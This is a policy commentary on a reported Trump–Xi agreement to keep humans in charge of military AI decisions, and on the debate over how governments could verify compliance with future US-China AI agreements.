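Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The reported agreement is much broader than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but much less definite. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026),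 reported only a general remark by Xi that AI should remain under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but afterwards he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Bessent told CNBC that the United States had to stay ahead in the AI race, and saw no conflict between that and the military understanding. His view is reasonable, because keeping a human in charge of an attack does not limit how good a country's AI can become, whereas a cap on training would.

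Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) reported in June, without naming an official or quoting a document, that the US government did not consider verification tools mature enough to support a treaty. Jeremie Harris, who co-founded the AI security company Gladstone AI and has interviewed arms control negotiators, said much the same to Liron Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*. He called a treaty a "non-starter" because ratification would take a two-thirds majority in the Senate. He expects Trump and Xi to make a deal directly after an AI disaster, when the United States can't yet check confidently whether China has stopped.

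The Senate may be less of an obstacle than Harris suggests. Nixon's 1972 agreement on missile launchers was not formally a treaty, and Congress approved it by simple majorities in both houses. Harris's point about timing is more serious, because governments that began developing verification tools after a disaster would have to negotiate without them. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to develop these tools faster now so that governments that distrust each other have the option of an agreement later. They are not certain that the benefits of slowing AI down would outweigh the drawbacks.

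Some of the preparation has begun outside government. On 24 November a group of Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study of what verification could contribute to American-Chinese cooperation on AI safety. An international group of scientists set a precedent for starting before politicians are ready, spending two decades developing and testing ideas that governments later used in the monitoring network for the nuclear test ban. Daley thinks AI is moving too fast for that timetable and suggests short rounds of testing, which could begin unofficially or separately in each country.
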